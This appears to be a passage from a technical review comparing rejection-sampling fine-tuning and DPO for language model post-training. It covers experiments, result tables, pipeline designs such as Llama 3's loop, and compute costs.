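At the common setting of β = 0.1, DPO halved the accuracy of the untrained model. At β = 5, it came within 1.1 points of RFT. That gap is weak evidence that RFT is better, because with 200 test questions and eight attempts at each, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points or more. The best β was also the largest tested, so a larger value might have done better.

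A 90% preference takes a margin of 22 nats at β = 0.1 but only 0.44 nats at β = 5. The most successful DPO run was therefore the one whose loss encouraged the least change in the model. Hiss and colleagues suspect that the judge's choices were mostly noise. On these problems, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much larger, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hiss and colleagues also cite *Tulu 3* as a precedent for a large β, but that recipe divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, so for a 200-token completion its β of 5 corresponds to about 0.025 on the scale used here.

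The order reversed on GSM8K, the school-level word problems. RFT on 2,302 questions that the model always solved barely changed its accuracy, from 67.8% to 68.1%. DPO on the same questions gave 67.7% when the pairs were chosen at random, 69.3% when the model judged them itself and 75.5% when the 30-billion-parameter judge did. All these runs used the same pool of correct solutions, so the gain came from the choice of pairs. It did not carry over to the instruction-tuned version of the model, which had more training and scored 84.3% before DPO with the large judge and 84.4% after.

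### Hard questions

Hiss and colleagues also ran a more conventional comparison, on chain-sum problems that the model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. For these problems, a verifier can supply pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. The last row of the table shows σ-RRHF, which trains the model to imitate the top-ranked completion and penalises it whenever it gives a lower-ranked completion a higher probability per token than a higher-ranked one.

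| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| RFT on all correct completions | 30.19% | 73.00% |
| DPO, random correct and random incorrect completion | 29.56% | 60.50% |
| DPO, judge's best correct and worst incorrect completion | 34.94% | 62.00% |
| σ-RRHF, judge's ranking | 39.75% | 77.50% |

With random pairs, DPO did no better than RFT on a single attempt. With pairs picked by the judge, DPO solved almost five points more of the problems than RFT on a single attempt, but its share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 11 points lower. DPO made the model more reliable on some problems but reduced the variety of approaches it tried on the rest.

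RFT may trail DPO in the table because it does not use the judge, rather than because it discards the failures. In an ablation of σ-RRHF, the researchers removed the ranking penalty, which leaves plain SFT on the judge's top-ranked completion. Single-attempt accuracy fell by only about one point from its peak. This suggests that best-of-eight RFT would have scored around 39%, higher than either DPO run.

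### One method after the other

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) used both methods in sequence. Their models predict the main product of a chemical reaction from its ingredients, and a program checks whether the predicted molecule matches the recorded one exactly. The training set has 40,000 reactions and the test set 5,000.

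The researchers first trained two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, on explanations written by Kimi K3, a large open model that was given the recorded product. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 1.2% to 31.0%. For the RFT stage, they sampled eight completions per reaction from the smaller model and trained it on the 47,492 that were correct and not too long. For the DPO stage, they sampled 16 completions per reaction from the resulting model and paired a random correct one with the incorrect one whose molecule was most similar to the right answer. The loss used β = 0.1 and included an SFT term on the chosen completion.

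| Training after imitation of Kimi K3 | 8B | 8B, strict scoring | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 26.2% | 79.0% |
| RFT only | 38.9% | 34.5% | 79.3% |
| DPO only | 37.1% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| RFT, then DPO | 42.8% | 34.9% | 79.6% |

Skipping RFT lowered the smaller model's score by 5.7 points (95% interval 4.6 to 6.9). DPO did not lack data in that run, since the model before RFT yielded only 7% fewer preference pairs than the model after it. But the full pipeline also had an extra round of sampling and training. No run used two rounds of RFT or two rounds of DPO, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of combining the methods from the benefit of training for longer.

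The strict scoring accepts an answer only if the model marks the end of its reasoning. This mark was missing from 10.5% of responses after RFT and 18.5% after DPO. Under this rule, the gain from adding DPO after RFT shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.4, which is within sampling error, but the gain from RFT remains. A developer whose software reads only the final answer would have seen almost no benefit from DPO.

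For the larger model, skipping RFT made a difference of 0.8 points (p = 0.026, uncorrected for multiple tests). The researchers trained each configuration only once, and a second run could easily differ by as much. The larger model was already correct in 85.8% of its samples on the training reactions, compared with 16.6% for the smaller one. Only 30% of the reactions gave it both the correct and incorrect samples needed to build a pair. Aneesh and colleagues recommend measuring how often a model fails on the training data before using either method.

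Both stages mainly made the smaller model more consistent. From the first stage to the last, its accuracy on a single attempt rose by 12.9 points, but the share of reactions it solved at least once in nine attempts rose by only 4.1. When users told the model that a correct answer was wrong, it gave up 31.0% of these answers before RFT, 21.5% after RFT and 32.3% after DPO. None of the preference pairs concerned such feedback, and the researchers do not establish why DPO reversed the improvement.

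### Pairs from the rejected samples

Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, turned the completions that RFT would discard into preference pairs. Their method samples 16 completions per prompt from the SFT model, scores them with a reward model and considers all 120 possible pairs. It keeps a pair if

$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta$$

where τ is a temperature and η a threshold. With τ = 1 and η = 0.85, the gap in reward must exceed 1.73. For the four completions about autumn leaves, this rule keeps three pairs: the clear explanation over the vague answer, and each of the two full explanations over the frost answer. It drops the comparison between the two explanations, whose scores differ by only 0.7. Lowering η to 0.80 would add the vague answer over the frost answer.

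The researchers compared this rule with RFT and simpler forms of DPO, all starting from the same Llama-2-7B model. The table gives results for 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 judged both benchmarks. The win rates are against an older OpenAI model and have standard errors of two to three points.

| Training | Pairs or completions | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
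| SFT only | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| RFT on the best of 16 | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO, best over a random other | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best over worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

RFT and best-over-worst DPO used the same completions and scores here, so this is the cleanest comparison of the two losses on open-ended requests. DPO led by 12 points on AlpacaEval, but by only one point (69.2% against 68.2%) on a second set of prompts, from the WebGPT question-answering data. RFT's failure on the first set may be due more to that one run than to the method. Khaki and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, and they describe no search over learning rates or epochs for RFT.

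Using more than one pair per prompt seems to help, but only up to a point. With the WebGPT prompts and the stronger of two reward models, lowering η from 0.85 to 0.80 doubled the number of pairs and cut the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

RSO, an earlier method by Liu and colleagues (2023), uses rejection sampling to try to draw the DPO pairs from the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective instead of the SFT model. In the textbook procedure, a completion with reward $r$ is kept with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$. At β = 1, the four leaf completions would be kept with probabilities of 100%, 50%, 15% and 3%, which reproduces the proportions of the optimal policy. RSO then ranks the kept completions in a tournament. Khaki and colleagues consider their own rule less computationally demanding, since it needs only a fixed number of samples and one score for each.

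### What the failures are worth

Two papers from 2024 tried to explain why incorrect completions help. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, and trained seven-billion-parameter models on them. RFT on a model's own correct solutions to these problems worked as well as SFT on the large models' solutions to twice as many problems. The researchers think this is because a model can learn text that resembles its own without memorising it.

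Adding still more correct solutions for the same problems could leave accuracy flat or even lower it, because some contained wrong or irrelevant steps that the model learned. Standard DPO, with the large model's solution as chosen and one of the policy's incorrect solutions as rejected, did not solve this, and its accuracy largely stopped improving as the number of problems grew.

An incorrect solution usually contains some correct steps. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem. In one attempt, the chance is still 60% after the first step, 55% after the second, and zero after the third, where the model drops a minus sign. Setlur and colleagues call a step like the third the "first pit", and they find it by sampling many continuations from each point in the solution. Their per-step DPO ends the rejected solution at that step, so the loss excludes everything the model wrote afterwards.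 They show that this construction is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the expected success rate (−55 percentage points for the third step).

Per-step DPO did as well as SFT did with eight times as much data. The gain in accuracy is modest, because accuracy rises slowly with data of this kind. In the researchers' fit, the error rate is proportional to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on the harder MATH problems, where $D$ is the amount of data. Eight times the data therefore removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH.

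*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) groups methods that sample from the current policy with methods that lower the probability of bad completions, and calls both mode-seeking. Under a mode-seeking objective, the policy can concentrate its probability on some good answers and give little to others. SFT penalises the policy for giving a low probability to any completion in the dataset, so the policy has to cover them all, even if raising the probability of some also raises that of similar bad answers. This fits the later results of Hiss and colleagues on hard questions, where DPO improved accuracy on a single attempt but reduced coverage over eight attempts.

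Later work gives more support to the narrow claim that well-chosen failures help than to the broad claim that failures help in general. In the hard chain-sum experiment, DPO with random failures matched RFT, and DPO did better only when the judge chose the pairs. Chaudhry's results for GRPO, which also learns from failures, differ from those of Xiong and colleagues.

### A strong teacher or a strong judge

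A developer with access to a better model can ask it to write answers instead of judging them. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback disappears when compared with this option. Open recipes at the time used answers from GPT-3.5 for SFT and then preferences from the stronger GPT-4 for DPO.

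The researchers gave several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, the same prompts. In the pipeline with feedback, SFT used 10% of the prompts and DPO the other 90%. Each preference pair had one answer from the teacher and one from the SFT model, which worked better than two answers from the SFT model. For most of the models, feedback from GPT-4 raised the win rate by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model. Adding GPT-4 feedback after SFT on GPT-4's answers brought no significant improvement in the case shown.

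This compares DPO with imitation of a teacher, whereas RFT imitates the policy's own best outputs, so the result does not apply directly to RFT. The evaluation also used GPT-4 as the judge, and it may favour models that write as it does. Still, the central point held up in Aneesh and colleagues' chemistry experiment, where imitating Kimi K3 raised the 27-billion-parameter model from 26.3% to 79.0% and neither RFT nor DPO added anything measurable.

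Later work has also shown the limits of this argument. Geng and colleagues used DPO to improve a policy with answers weaker than its own, while SFT on those answers made it worse. Lanchantin and colleagues used DPO to improve a policy with answers it had written itself. SFT needs completions better than those the policy usually produces. It may be enough when a stronger model can write them, but a company training the strongest model available has no stronger model to use.

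### Unequal tuning and unequal labels

The three studies that pit RFT against DPO on the policy's own completions differ in more than the task.

| Study | Labels for RFT | Labels for DPO | β | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiss and colleagues, questions always solved | Verifier | Judge's ranking of correct completions | 0.1 to 5 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both |
| Hiss and colleagues, hard questions | Verifier | Verifier, with or without a judge | 0.1 to 5 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for both |
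| Aneesh and colleagues, 8B | Verifier | Verifier | 0.1 | RFT $10^{-5}$, DPO $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Khaki and colleagues | Reward model | Reward model | 0.1 | DPO $10^{-6}$ |

Tuning alone can decide such a comparison. In the chain-sum experiment, DPO trailed RFT by 9.6 points with β = 0.1, but by only about 1.1 points after the researchers tuned β. The chemistry and RS-DPO experiments used only β = 0.1. That value may have suited them, since their labels were probably more reliable than those a small model gives its own answers, but neither study shows that it did.

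The bias can also run the other way. Khaki and colleagues ran RS-DPO with several thresholds and temperatures and reported every run on the same benchmarks, so the best run has an advantage over methods that were run only once. Best-over-worst DPO was run without such a search, so its 12-point lead over RFT is more reliable. In the chemistry study, RFT updated all the weights of the 8B model while DPO trained only a LoRA adapter, so RFT's 1.8-point lead is hard to attribute to the loss function.

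The larger problem is that DPO in the GSM8K experiment used a large judge's ranking of the correct completions, while the RFT baseline did not. That ranking adds information that a verifier cannot provide, so the 7.4-point gap between the two methods combines the effects of the judge and the change of loss. σ-RRHF used the same judge's ranking and still scored five points below DPO, so the loss probably mattered too.

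The fairest test would train both methods on the same ranking of the same completions. Only two of these results come close to that, and they conflict. *RS-DPO* found that DPO outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning on open-ended requests, by a wide margin on one prompt set and a negligible one on the other. On hard arithmetic, fine-tuning on the completion the judge ranked highest seems to have done better than DPO.

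### Llama 3's loop

Many developers use both methods. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the best-known example, a loop that ran for six rounds. In each round, the developers trained a reward model, largely on human preferences, and sampled 10 to 30 completions per prompt from the best chat model so far. They kept the highest-scoring completion for each prompt and ran SFT on these completions, along with synthetic data for particular skills and a small amount of human-written material. They then ran DPO and used the resulting model to generate samples for the next round.

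The DPO stage mainly used the newest preference data, which came from the strongest models of the previous rounds, so that the pairs resembled what the current policy would write. It used β = 0.1 and an SFT term with a weight of 0.2, the same values that Aneesh and colleagues chose. The developers also removed formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both completions of a pair, so the loss raises and lowers their probability at the same time, which had sometimes made the models repeat themselves or stop abruptly.

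Meta says it chose this design because it considered reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale than SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It also chose DPO because, in its reported tests against PPO, DPO needed less compute on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions.

Running SFT before DPO makes sense given how the two losses behave. SFT on the best samples makes good answers more likely without any risk of displacement, and DPO can then correct the mistakes the policy still makes. The chemistry results are consistent with this order, but Meta did not publish an experiment that reverses it.

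### Reinforcement learning before or after

Since 2024, reinforcement learning with verifiers has returned to most open recipes, and developers disagree about where to put it. *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* place it after DPO. When reinforcement learning follows DPO, benchmark scores measured right after DPO are a poor guide to the value of the DPO stage, as *Olmo 3* showed with its length-controlled pairs.

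Xu and colleagues put reinforcement learning first for their 70B Apertus model. Meta made a similar change for Llama 4 in 2025, using light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. Meta said that heavy SFT and DPO can over-constrain a model, limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and hurting reasoning, coding and mathematics. It published no figures for this claim, but the claim is consistent with Xiong and colleagues' results for RAFT++, where entropy fell before progress slowed.

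RFT can also come between two stages of reinforcement learning. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained a model with GRPO, sampled from it and kept about 600,000 good reasoning completions. They then fine-tuned the base model on these and other data and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. Here, RFT transfers a skill to a fresh copy of the model and adds readable formatting and general abilities that the first stage had done little to train.

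None of these recipes comes with a test of every order on the same data, so they show that several orders can work.

### The cost per prompt

RFT and DPO can use the same sampled completions and judgements, so the compute needed for both depends heavily on the number of completions. The table shows the compute for 16 completions of equal length and one epoch of training, where one unit is a forward pass of the policy over one completion. Generating a completion also takes about one unit, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about two.

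| Method | Sampling | Scores needed | Forward passes in training | Backward passes | Training units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT on the best completion | 16 units | 16 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| RFT on four correct completions | 16 units | 16 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| DPO on one pair | 16 units | 16 | 4, two of them by the reference model | 2 | 8 |
| RS-DPO with three pairs | 16 units | 16 | 12, six of them by the reference model | 6 | 24 |

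Sampling and training together take 19 units for best-of-16 RFT and 24 for DPO on one pair. Each further epoch adds three units for RFT and, if the developer stores the reference model's log-probabilities, six for DPO, so the gap widens. The developer can also store them for RS-DPO, where a completion that occurs in several pairs needs only one reference pass.

Judging can take more compute than everything else. A judge with ten times as many active parameters as the policy uses at least ten units to read one completion, or 160 for all 16. Comparing every pair takes even more, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of completions. Hiss and colleagues needed 28 comparisons to rank eight completions. Ranking 16 would take 120, or 240 if the judge saw each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues made 96 ratings per prompt for their offline data. Sharma and colleagues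 point out that a strong model may need more compute to compare two long answers than to write one. A verifier for mathematics uses almost no compute by comparison.

Measured GPU time can look quite different from such a count. Aneesh and colleagues report the following hours for their two models:

| Model and stage | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, RFT | 4.2 | 46.3 |
| 8B, DPO | about 8 at most | 20.4 |
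| 27B, RFT | 37.6 | 31.9 |
| 27B, DPO | about 60 at most | 4.5 |

DPO sampled twice as many completions per reaction and needs more passes per example, yet it took less total time for both models. It trained on 28,747 pairs for the 8B model and 12,079 for the 27B model, while RFT used 47,492 and 98,731 completions. For the 8B model, DPO also updated only a small adapter. At 27B, the two stages together used up to 134 GPU-hours and raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which is within sampling error.
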